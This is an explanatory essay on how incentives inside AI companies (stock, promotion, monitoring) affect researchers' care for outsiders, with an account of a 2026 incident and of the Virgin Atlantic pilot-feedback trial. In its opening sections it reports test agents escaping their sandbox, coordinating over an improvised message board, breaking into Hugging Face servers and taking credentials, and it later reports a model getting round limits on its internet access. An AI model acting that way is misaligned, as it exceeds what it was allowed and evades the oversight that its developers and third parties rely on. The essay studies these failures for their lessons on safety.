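# Incentives inside AI companies that make researchers account for the risks they impose on others

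## Why might an AI researcher not count the risks that fall on others?

AI companies, meaning here the firms that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, employ researchers whose experiments can endanger people outside the company. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people who had no say in the action that caused it. A person internalises such a harm by weighing it as if it were their own. Employers can change what an employee weighs by recording what the employee does, giving feedback on how it went, setting targets, or paying for results, either immediately or years later. It is not yet known whether any of this would make AI researchers more careful of outsiders, and an accident in July 2026 is a useful first case.

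That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, programs that take actions on a computer over many steps, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. It had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), looked for answers to their test problems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to a longer OpenAI technical report.

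OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated over an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Most public information about the people involved, as opposed to the software, therefore comes from OpenAI and journalists.

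Hugging Face had no say in the test, and neither did the customer of the cloud company Modal whose application the agents took over on the way. OpenAI reported no effect on its own products or its customers' data, but the agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. It later paused some training and moved staff onto security work, at what it called significant cost. OpenAI therefore bore part of the damage, and only the part that fell on others is an externality. The size of that part in money is unclear. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported a demand that OpenAI had not agreed to by 27 July, but the amount demanded may differ from the harm done.

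### Two gaps

Between an experiment's full cost and the person who runs it there are two gaps, and it is easy to run them together.

One gap is between all the harm an experiment might do to society and the part the company would end up paying for. Customers sometimes narrow this gap by paying less for unsafe products. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gave the example of a car without working brakes. But a car's buyer usually rides in it, while Hugging Face was hurt by a test without being a customer. The same post argued that competition can lead AI companies to under-invest in safety even if they and their employees sincerely want it, because a company may rush if it expects a rival to reach the market first. The post supported this with hypothetical scenarios rather than data, but the reasoning is sound within those limits.

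The other gap is between the company and the researcher. Even a company that wants a precaution has to get its employees to take it. This is a principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) relies on an employee (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. A manager can see that an evaluation finished on Thursday, but is much less likely to see that the researcher skimmed the logs or didn't pursue a doubt about the network settings. If pay and promotion depend on finishing the evaluation, pursuing that doubt takes time and brings the researcher no reward.

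An incentive scheme inside an AI company brings researchers' priorities closer to the company's by leading them to give more weight to whatever the company rewards. It brings the company's priorities into line with society's only if the people who run the company want that.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher could run one more check before an experiment, which would cost $50,000 in delay and lower the chance of a serious incident by 1 in 1,000. The incident would cost the company $20 million and outsiders $180 million, so the check would save the company an expected $20,000 and outsiders an expected $180,000. The check is worth its cost if the researcher counts both savings, but not if the researcher counts only the company's.

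| | Cost of the check | Expected saving | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| Outsiders | $0 | $180,000 | +$180,000 |
| Everyone together | $50,000 | $200,000 | +$150,000 |

When a safety check would benefit society overall but not the company, the researcher has even less reason than the company to run it. The check delays the researcher's own project, and the researcher receives almost none of what it saves the company or society.

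If this company had a perfect incentive scheme, one that made the researcher feel every dollar the company gained or lost, the researcher would skip the check. That would be the right decision for the company, because the check costs $50,000 and saves it only $20,000. The scheme would help if the check cost $15,000. The check would then leave the company $5,000 ahead, but a researcher with no stake in that saving might not bother with it. For any check costing between $20,000 and $200,000, however, stronger incentives inside the company do nothing for outsiders unless the company deliberately counts their losses along with its own. Doing so would cost the company $30,000 for each $50,000 check.

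Alternatively, a court or regulator could make the company pay for part of the outsiders' loss. If the company had to cover $30 million of the $180 million, or a sixth, its expected saving from the check would rise to $50,000 and it would break even. Liability for a small part of the loss can therefore change a decision like this one.

Lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are a rough attempt to make OpenAI account for the risks it imposes on others. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI for what it calls "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI told reporters the suit was "without merit", according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. The group wants a court order and its legal costs but no damages,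 and Hugging Face itself has not sued, as Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face* noted. A win would therefore restrict what OpenAI may do but would not make it pay for much of Hugging Face's loss. California has also brought a civil suit, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. The filing alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and that it had made only 27 of those cases public.

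The 1 in 1,000 chance is the least certain number in the example, and no one at an AI company can look it up. A team that ran the check 200 times would have roughly a one in five chance of having prevented an incident, but its records would probably look the same whether or not it had. This makes it hard to reward the team for preventing one.

### Would the developers not suffer too?

Some people doubt that externalities are the main problem with AI. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, its developers and their families would be among the victims, so the worst harms are not external to them, and a rational, well-informed developer would have every reason to avoid causing them. On this view, the main problem is ignorance. Nobody can predict very well what these systems will do, and a penalty for causing harm does little to deter a developer who does not see the harm coming.

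The externality is partial because the researcher also bears some of the risk, but one person's share of a harm spread over everyone is small. Suppose a shortcut would finish a project a week early but add one in a million to the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, while the researcher's own added chance of dying is one in a million. Someone who values his or her own life at $10 million when weighing small risks should pay about $10 to avoid that chance, and finishing a week early is worth more than that to almost anybody.

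Self-interest does strongly restrain researchers when the danger is large and they believe in it. At a chance of one in a hundred, the same calculation gives $100,000. But most research decisions are small, and each adds a little risk that is easy to accept. Self-preservation also gives researchers no reason to prevent accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, which put nobody at OpenAI in personal danger.

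The point about ignorance is a good one all the same, and it bears on which incentives are worth trying.

### Not caring, not knowing, not being able to act

A researcher who doesn't take a precaution that would protect outsiders may not care enough about them, may care but not know about the risk, or may know about it but have no power to act. These cases can look the same to an observer, but incentives affect each one differently.

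When a researcher knows of a risk and could act on it but gives it too little weight, a reward or penalty can in principle lead them to give it enough. It can also draw effort away from whatever it doesn't cover. Indifference may not be the usual problem at AI companies, though, and some employees care about risks without needing a bonus. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported in the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

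Researchers may not count a risk because they don't know about it, which seems to explain much of what happened at OpenAI. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. In early July agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been using for this, and security staff opened an incident. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, reports that evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack,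 which Hugging Face had publicly announced four days earlier.

A bonus for avoiding harm has no direct effect on researchers who don't know that harm is occurring. Monitoring (recording what employees do, with their knowledge) and performance feedback (telling them how they did on some measure) seem better suited to this problem, provided they cover the right things. OpenAI estimated that its current system for watching models would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was judging its own remedy in hindsight, but the estimate suggests that staff had too little information. Not knowing can be hard to separate from not caring, though, because someone who would have to delay a project if they found a problem has a reason not to look very hard. In that case, paying people to look might help.

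A researcher may also notice a risk but be unable to act on it. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives were told that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no security protocols. The account relies on unnamed employees, but also on messages that the reporters saw. If it is accurate, doubling those employees' reward for safety would have changed nothing, because they had already noticed the risk and raised it with the people who could decide. They had neither the authority to delay a test nor a boss with a reason to do so.

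Some of OpenAI's remedies since then are about authority. It plans to spell out who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, and it probably also makes caution easier for employees, because someone who stops a run under such a rule is following instructions rather than choosing to confront colleagues who want their results.

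On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may not have understood what they were looking at, they may have understood it but thought too little about who else could get hurt, or they may have been reluctant to halt work that others were waiting for. OpenAI's published account does not establish which it was, and the company has said that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Without knowing the reason, a manager could not tell whether a new bonus would help.

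Direct evidence on which incentives would work is also missing. A preliminary search found no randomised trial of safety incentives inside a frontier AI company, though one may exist. Most of the causal evidence comes from other jobs, such as flying airliners and driving minibuses, where harm usually appears sooner and is easier to trace to one person.

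## What do AI companies reward their researchers for today?

Any safety incentive that an AI company introduces will have to compete with the rewards its researchers already get. At OpenAI the largest of these is stock, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That is about six times what Google's staff averaged before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. Salaries for many OpenAI roles start above $200,000, so they are probably a much smaller part of the average employee's pay. Stock grants also vary widely. An investor at Menlo Ventures told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded startup can get grants of $2 million to $4 million.

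OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an exception. He owns no stock in the company and earned $76,001 there in 2024, so the value of his shares can't be his reason for hurrying or delaying a launch.

Employees' stock usually vests, meaning that it becomes theirs in instalments as they stay at the company, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the rest. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic grants restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and that most of them vest over four years. The units also vest only once the registration for Anthropic's planned stock market listing takes effect, a "performance condition" that doesn't depend on the employee's own performance. The company filed for that listing on 26 October 2026. Neither condition requires an employee to take any precautions. Financial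 Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the same two conditions on the stock units that chief executive Dario Amodei received in 2025.

Most of Anthropic's staff are still early in this schedule. The company grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five had therefore joined within the previous 21 months. If their first grants vest evenly over four years, more than half of each grant had yet to vest.

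### What the stock does to a researcher's decisions

Companies give employees stock partly so that they will care about the company's value. How much the stock makes them care depends on how large a share of the company they own.

Suppose a researcher has a grant of $6 million vesting evenly over four years, or $1.5 million a year, which is OpenAI's average. At the $830 billion valuation Fore gives for OpenAI, the whole grant is about seven millionths of the company. The first row of the table is the safety check from the earlier example, net of what it saved the company.

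| Event | Effect on the company's value | Effect on the researcher's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Running the safety check | −$30,000 | −22 cents |
| An accident that costs the company $20 million | −$20 million | −$145 |
| A launch that adds 1% to the company's value | +$8.3 billion | +$60,000 |
| A disaster that halves the company's value | −$415 billion | −$3 million |
| The researcher's dismissal after one year | None | −$4.5 million |

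The stock hardly matters for everyday decisions. An accident that cost the company $20 million would reduce the grant's value by $145, and harm to outsiders that the company did not have to pay for would not reduce it at all.

A researcher's stock affects their incentives only when an event is large enough to change the value of the whole company. It encourages caution if the researcher thinks a disaster could ruin the company, and speed if investors expect the first company with a better model to take the market. In an ordinary week it probably encourages speed, because launches come several times a year and investors can react the same day, whereas a disaster may never come.

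A common worry is that stock options can make gambling attractive. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so its holder gains when the share price rises and has nothing more to lose once it falls below the fixed price. This probably matters little at Anthropic for now, because someone holding the average option there still has plenty to lose. That option lets its holder buy a share for $2.89, and holders who sold in an offer that Anthropic completed in April 2026 got $25.91 per share. If the share price halved from there, the gain from exercising the option would fall by 56%.

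How soon employees can sell their shares seems more important, since a researcher who has sold shares loses nothing on them if a harm comes to light afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic offered to let people who had been at the company for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The April 2026 offer came to about $4.66 billion. After the planned listing, eligible employees may transfer up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% once the company has released its results for 2026. Vesting delays part of a researcher's pay for a set time, regardless of whether the work did any harm.

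The planned listing could also affect how Anthropic's staff treat bad news. A serious public incident might delay the listing, and with it everybody's stock units. This gives staff a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about the ones that happen.

The researcher in the example loses about 30,000 times as much money from being dismissed as from the $20 million accident. A large unvested grant therefore mainly gives people a reason to stay employed, which magnifies the effect of whatever the company already rewards and punishes. The grant will make researchers more careful if the company dismisses people for careless experiments, and more reluctant to hold up launches if it dismisses people for that.

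### Promotion, computing power and credit

Outsiders can use a company's filings to learn what it pays, but they mostly have to rely on former employees to learn what it promotes people for. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and stayed for about a year, gives a fairly detailed account in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). He left on good terms and described only the parts of the company he saw.

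French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had mostly promoted leaders for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at presentations or office politics counted for less than it might elsewhere. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and teams quickly formed around the ones that showed promise. His team's leader told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

Somebody with a good idea for a safety tool could presumably start building it in the same way. But French-Owen also wrote that most research got done because a problem had caught a researcher's interest, and that problems people considered boring or solved probably didn't get worked on. Reading the logs of one uneventful evaluation after another is boring, and it seems unlikely to count as a good idea when promotions are decided.

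Launches bring a different kind of reward. French-Owen helped build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a team of about 17 wrote and released in seven weeks. He worked most weekends and until 11 or midnight most nights, but he called the launch one of the highlights of his career and described switching the product on and watching users pour in. Within 53 days Codex had proposed 630,000 code changes to public projects, which gave him a count of his results that an engineer who prevents an accident doesn't have.

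Computing power is a reward too, because a researcher cannot test a large idea without a large share of the company's processors. French-Owen wrote that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible compared with the cost of computing power. Ideas there began as small experiments, and the company built those with promising results into bigger training runs. A researcher who wants an idea in the next big model therefore needs promising early results, which a precaution against a rare accident can seldom provide.

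In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said that 20% of its computing power would go to safety research. It dissolved the team within a year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He had been arguing with the company's leaders over its priorities for some time, so this is one side of a dispute, but he was well placed to know what resources his team received.

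Elsewhere in science, researchers build careers on published papers. French-Owen thought that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished and that the company should release more of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. A company can have good reasons to withhold safety research, for instance if it explains how to get around a safeguard. This still puts the researcher at a disadvantage, because other employers cannot judge work they have not seen.

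### How many people work on safety, and how much time they have

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. A Bloomberg columnist had asked for the count after the companies declined to give their own figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work involved safety. It counted generously, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws.

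OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none of them offered a better one; xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the figure for its own staff, 119, "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. An engineer who builds a secure test environment does safety work whatever their job title, and a search of public profiles will miss many such people. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work gets done. It is a better guide to a researcher's career prospects, because it roughly indicates how many jobs have safety as their main task. Even if the true number were three times as high, about nine in ten employees would have some other main task, and their careers would presumably depend on how well they did it.

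French-Owen thought OpenAI had more people working on safety than its critics supposed. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making biological weapons. Fewer people worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power. The Hugging Face break-in, a year after he wrote, looks more like one of the theoretical risks.

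David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 after three and a half years there, gave a much more critical account. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, he had led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

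One of Robinson's examples was an incident after the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it was supposed to. Robinson saw such failures as the natural result of working fast and loosely rather than of unusual negligence, and pointed out that Anthropic had also switched off some of its safeguards by mistake. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add layers of backup so that one person's error does not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor than this".

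Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with their current models that they had little time for anything larger, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which drew on Business Insider. If lack of time was the obstacle, his team needed more people or a slower schedule rather than a bonus. Robinson concluded that the companies also needed incentives from outside.

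OpenAI replied that it keeps tightening its security procedures, makes sure its models do not develop faster than it can manage, and does not hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary. It did pause training after the Hugging Face break-in, which gives the last claim some support. But that pause came after the harm, and Robinson's complaint was that the company waits for things to go wrong. His account is one person's view, and he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. He also worked on reports and policy, so he may have seen less of how managers treat the researchers who train models.

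### What it costs to speak up

Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees' equity conditional on a promise not to disparage the company. That year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while offering few details. The criticism is fair but limited, because people bound by confidentiality agreements would offer few details whether or not their accusation was true.

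An employee with a large unvested grant has reason to be careful about raising objections even without such an agreement. The researcher in the example above would lose $4.5 million if dismissed after a year. If an objection carried a 1% chance of dismissal, its expected cost would be $45,000, while the safety check it argued for would not increase the grant. The 1% is invented, and at many companies an objection through the proper channels may carry no such risk or may even earn some credit. But even a small perceived chance of dismissal can discourage a researcher with that much to lose.

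Employees will judge that chance partly by what happens to their colleagues. Shortly before Robinson's resignation became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, whom the company accused of mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report did not connect the dismissals with his resignation. OpenAI may have been enforcing a rule any company would enforce, since leaked details of a security weakness can put outsiders at risk. Staff who do not know the facts could still take the dismissals as a warning against raising concerns, and the company cannot fully correct that impression without publishing them.

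*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting. The survey deserves little weight. The agency published it on its own blog, and the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so someone who let an inflated sales claim pass would count among the 82%. The "AI workers" also need not work on frontier models. The figure therefore cannot show how often researchers at AI companies keep quiet about dangers to outsiders. At most it suggests that some people who work on AI consider their equity when deciding whether to raise a concern.

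### Concern that nobody pays for

Many of these employees seem to care about outsiders anyway. French-Owen wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing, and that the company was more serious than people might expect because the stakes felt so high. He is sympathetic to his former colleagues, but the actions of the companies' critics also suggest that employees care. Kokotajlo and Robinson left some of the best-paid jobs in the world and then publicly criticised their old employer. So did Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who warned after leaving OpenAI in 2026 that it was tuning its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

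Resignations are a biased sample, because people who are content with how their company handles risk seldom write essays about it. Resignations also affect the company. When someone who worries about risks to outsiders leaves, the remaining staff worry slightly less on average, and there is one fewer person who might object to the next doubtful experiment.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects alongside those of its stockholders. It also has an unusual arrangement that lets employees gain a little influence over the company by pledging shares to charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares will carry votes on a few matters but no right to any money. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the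 company will distribute them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares that employees have pledged to charity.

The pledges suggest that these employees care about more than their own wealth. But they still have a financial incentive to move quickly, because a charity also gets more if the share price rises. An employee who has pledged most of a fortune to preventing disease might feel that delaying a launch would lead to more deaths.

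## What happened when an airline monitored, targeted and rewarded its captains?

In 2014 Virgin Atlantic tried to get its captains to burn less fuel. Captains have the final say on how much fuel an aircraft carries and how it flies, but the airline pays for the fuel, and the carbon dioxide affects everybody. The airline couldn't offer a bonus for saving fuel because the pilots were strongly unionised, so it let three economists try monitoring, feedback, targets and small donations to charity instead. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe reported the results in a 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published a later version in 2020.

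Captains resemble AI researchers more closely than do the fruit pickers and tree planters in many earlier experiments on incentives. They earned roughly $175,000 to $225,000 a year, had been with the airline for 17 years on average, and took pride in their skill. Some economists expected that monitoring such people would achieve nothing, or would even make their work worse by implying that the company didn't trust them.

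### Three ways to save fuel

The economists and the airline picked three things a captain can do to save fuel and recorded, for every flight, whether the captain did each one.

"Fuel load" concerned how much fuel captains added in the last half-hour or so before departure. A captain orders most of the fuel earlier, usually about 90% of what the flight should need. Once nearly all the passengers and cargo are aboard, the crew learn the aircraft's final weight, and the captain uses a standard formula to calculate how much fuel to add. The captain then repeats the calculation to include the fuel needed to carry that extra weight. A flight counted as a success if it left with no more than 200 kg above the correct amount. Virgin thought captains should achieve this every time, but they did so on 42% of flights in the 13 months before the experiment.

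"Efficient flight" meant burning no more fuel between take-off and landing than the updated flight plan projected. Captains could achieve this by asking air traffic control for a better altitude or a shortcut, by keeping to the ideal speed, or by setting the flaps well. They had met this standard on 31% of flights. "Efficient taxi" meant shutting down at least one engine on the way to the gate after landing, which they had done on 34% of flights. Weather or an awkward runway layout sometimes made these two impractical, but the airline believed they were possible on most flights.

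### Four groups of captains

All 335 eligible captains took part, so the results don't depend on who volunteered. In January 2014 Virgin wrote to tell them that a study of the three behaviours would begin on 1 February. The economists sorted the captains into sets of four with similar records and randomly sent one from each set to each of four groups. J-PAL's *Managerial Practices for Improved Productivity of Skilled Workers in the UK*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the size of each group:

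- 85 captains knew that the airline was recording their behaviour but heard nothing more.
- 85 also got a monthly letter at home with the percentage of the previous month's flights on which they had scored a hit for each behaviour.
- 81 got the same letter plus a personal target for each behaviour, set 25 percentage points above their own past record and never above 90%. A captain who had shut down an engine on 34% of flights therefore had a target of 59%.
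- 84 got the letter, the targets and a prosocial incentive, meaning a reward that goes to somebody else. Each month the scheme gave £10 to charity for every target the captain met, up to £240 over the eight months.

A captain flew about five flights a month, so shutting down an engine on one more flight could raise that month's score by 20 points. The scores in the letters were therefore a fairly noisy measure of a captain's performance.

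No captain's pay or career depended on the results. *A new approach to an age-old problem* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2017), an earlier draft of the paper, quotes the letter sent to every captain. The letter promised anonymity, denied in bold type that the airline was moving towards a "fuel league table", and said that flight operations managers would not see what each captain was doing.

### The results

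The economists had data on 42,012 flights from January 2013 to March 2015. They estimated the effect of the letters by subtracting the change in the monitoring group, which got no letters, from the change in each group that did. For instance, captains with targets went from shutting down an engine on 34.8% of flights to 62.2%, a rise of 27.4 points. The rate in the monitoring group rose by 15.5 points over the same period, so the feedback and targets together added about 12 points. This estimate fell to 9.6 points after the economists adjusted for the weather, the airport, the type of aircraft and earlier trends.

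The table gives the adjusted results in percentage points. The monitoring column compares the monitoring group with its own earlier performance, and the last three columns show what each package added to that change. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Behaviour | Monitoring group before the study | Monitoring | Feedback added | Feedback and target added | Feedback, target and charity added |
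|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel load | 42.1% | +3.3 | +0.7* | +2.2* | +2.5* |
| Efficient flight | 31.1% | +13.2 | +1.7* | +3.7 | +4.7 |
| Efficient taxi | 35.2% | +3.8 | +7.9 | +9.6 | +8.8 |

One passage of the working paper gives the figures in the last two columns the other way round. The order above follows the paper's main regression table and its direct comparison of the two groups. Whichever order is correct, the charity payments made no clear difference.

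Feedback alone clearly helped only with taxiing. Adding targets also brought a clear gain in flight. On average, captains with targets met the one for taxiing, came close to the one for in-flight performance, and fell about 20 points short of the one for fuel load.

Everyone with a target also got feedback, so it is harder to say how much of this came from the target itself. Captains with targets did better than captains with feedback alone by 1.5 to 2 points on each behaviour, but each gap could be due to chance. Gosnell and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing the two groups that had targets with the other two groups combined. But half of that comparison group had no feedback, which may explain some of the difference. The 2017 draft made the fairer comparison, with the feedback group only, and found that targets helped in the air and perhaps with taxiing. I would also be cautious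 about the fuel figures, which show an extra saving of 150 kg per flight from feedback and 165 kg from feedback with a target.

The charity payments may have been too small to matter. A captain who met every target for eight months would have earned £240 for charity, or about 0.2% of a year's salary, and only 18 captains chose which of the five charities would get the money. The margin of error is about 3 or 4 points, so the payments could still have had a modest benefit. Other trials give a better idea of when charity rewards work.

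The letters changed taxiing the most, and captains and airline staff had told the economists that taxiing with an engine off took the least effort of the three behaviours. It also saved the least fuel, about 230 tonnes out of 6,500 when Gosnell and colleagues estimated the savings from each behaviour separately, compared with 3,900 for flying efficiently. A manager who looked only at the percentages would have overestimated what the letters achieved.

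### Did monitoring really save most of the fuel?

The economists' main estimate is that the whole programme saved 7,769 tonnes of fuel. Feedback, targets and charity together account for 1,355 tonnes. The other 6,400 or so, more than four-fifths of the total, come from the change that followed the announcement of monitoring. That change saved about 496 kg per flight, less than 1% of what an average flight burned, across nearly 13,000 flights.

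The evidence for this larger number is weaker. The airline and the unions insisted on telling every captain about the study, so the economists had no uninformed group and could only compare captains with their own past behaviour. Anything else that changed around February 2014 could have contributed. If Virgin had started drawing up its flight plans differently, for example, the in-flight score would have shifted for everybody. Comparisons between the randomised groups don't have this problem, because such a change would have affected all the groups equally.

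The estimated effect of monitoring on taxiing depends heavily on the method. Captains were already shutting down engines increasingly often before the study began. The 2017 draft's main results put the effect at 12.5 points, but the estimate fell to 3.8 once the economists accounted for this trend.

The in-flight result is more convincing. The score for all captains had not been trending upward beforehand, and it jumped by about 10 points in the first month. Something unrelated is unlikely to have caused that in the same month as the letter, so monitoring probably had a real effect, though its size is uncertain.

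It is also unclear why it worked. The economists' explanation is social pressure. In their model, captains have an idea of how much effort a good employee would make, and feel uncomfortable about making less. The discomfort is

π × (e* − e)

where e* is the good employee's effort, e is the captain's own, and π is the chance that the airline notices. A captain who is 10 units short feels 1 unit of discomfort if the airline has a 1 in 10 chance of noticing, and 9 units if it has a 9 in 10 chance. Monitoring raises π, so it can increase effort even though nobody's pay is at stake. It does nothing for captains who already do as much as they think they should.

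The model assumes employees know what a good employee would do. The captains did know, since the three behaviours were already in the airline's standard procedures. A researcher at an AI company who thinks skimming the logs is normal would feel no pressure to read them more closely, however carefully the company watched.

In the 2017 draft, Gosnell and colleagues also suggested that captains may have learned from the letter that the airline cared about fuel. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. An AI company would want to know which is right, because telling researchers that a check matters takes much less work than recording whether they run it.

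### What lasted, and what the captains thought

The last feedback letters went out in October 2014, and the economists followed the captains for another six months. Over that period, captains who had only been monitored still did better than before the study on fuel load (by 4.3 points) and in the air (by 23.9 points). They no longer did better on taxiing once the economists allowed for the earlier trend.

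The in-flight figure is strangely large. The monitoring group's raw score kept rising after the study ended, from 47.6% to 54.8%. Captains may have formed good habits, or they may have believed the airline was still watching, though the economists did not ask them whether they believed this. Something besides monitoring could also have been improving the scores all along.

After the letters stopped, the captains who had received them no longer did better than the monitoring group on fuel load or in flight. On taxiing, the group with targets alone kept a lead of 7.8 points over the monitoring group, and the group with targets and charity donations kept a lead of 6.2 points. It seems that an easy habit can continue without the letters, while harder tasks need continuing feedback.

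Virgin later went back to individual feedback, using an app from Signol, a start-up that the researchers had helped to support, according to J-PAL. AviationPros' *Virgin Atlantic Saves 1,000 Tonnes of Fuel in Industry-Leading Pilot Led Program* (2022) reported that the airline saved 1,000 tonnes of fuel in less than six months. The figure is a company claim and weaker evidence than the trial, but it suggests that the airline thought feedback was worth paying for.

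The captains did not seem to resent any of this. In a survey four months after the study, 79% of those who replied wanted some version of the letters to continue, and 6% preferred things as they were before. Captains in the charity group rated their job satisfaction 6.5% higher than the monitoring group did, a difference of 0.37 points on an eleven-point scale, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. The 40% of captains who did not reply may also have included those who were most annoyed.

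The captains' goodwill may have depended on the promises in the first letter. Virgin could promise to keep individual results from managers because a captain who wasted some fuel had done nothing very serious. An AI company that found a researcher running dangerous experiments could hardly promise to ignore it. Researchers with millions of dollars in unvested stock might then see monitoring as a threat to their jobs, and the experiment provides little evidence of how skilled people respond to such a threat.

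### Did the scheme solve an externality?

The 2017 draft was subtitled "Solving Externalities by Incenting Workers Directly", and the programme did benefit people outside the airline. Burning a tonne of jet fuel releases 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the full fuel saving prevented about 24,500 tonnes of emissions. Gosnell and colleagues valued this at $0.5 million to $2 million, depending on the damage assumed per tonne.

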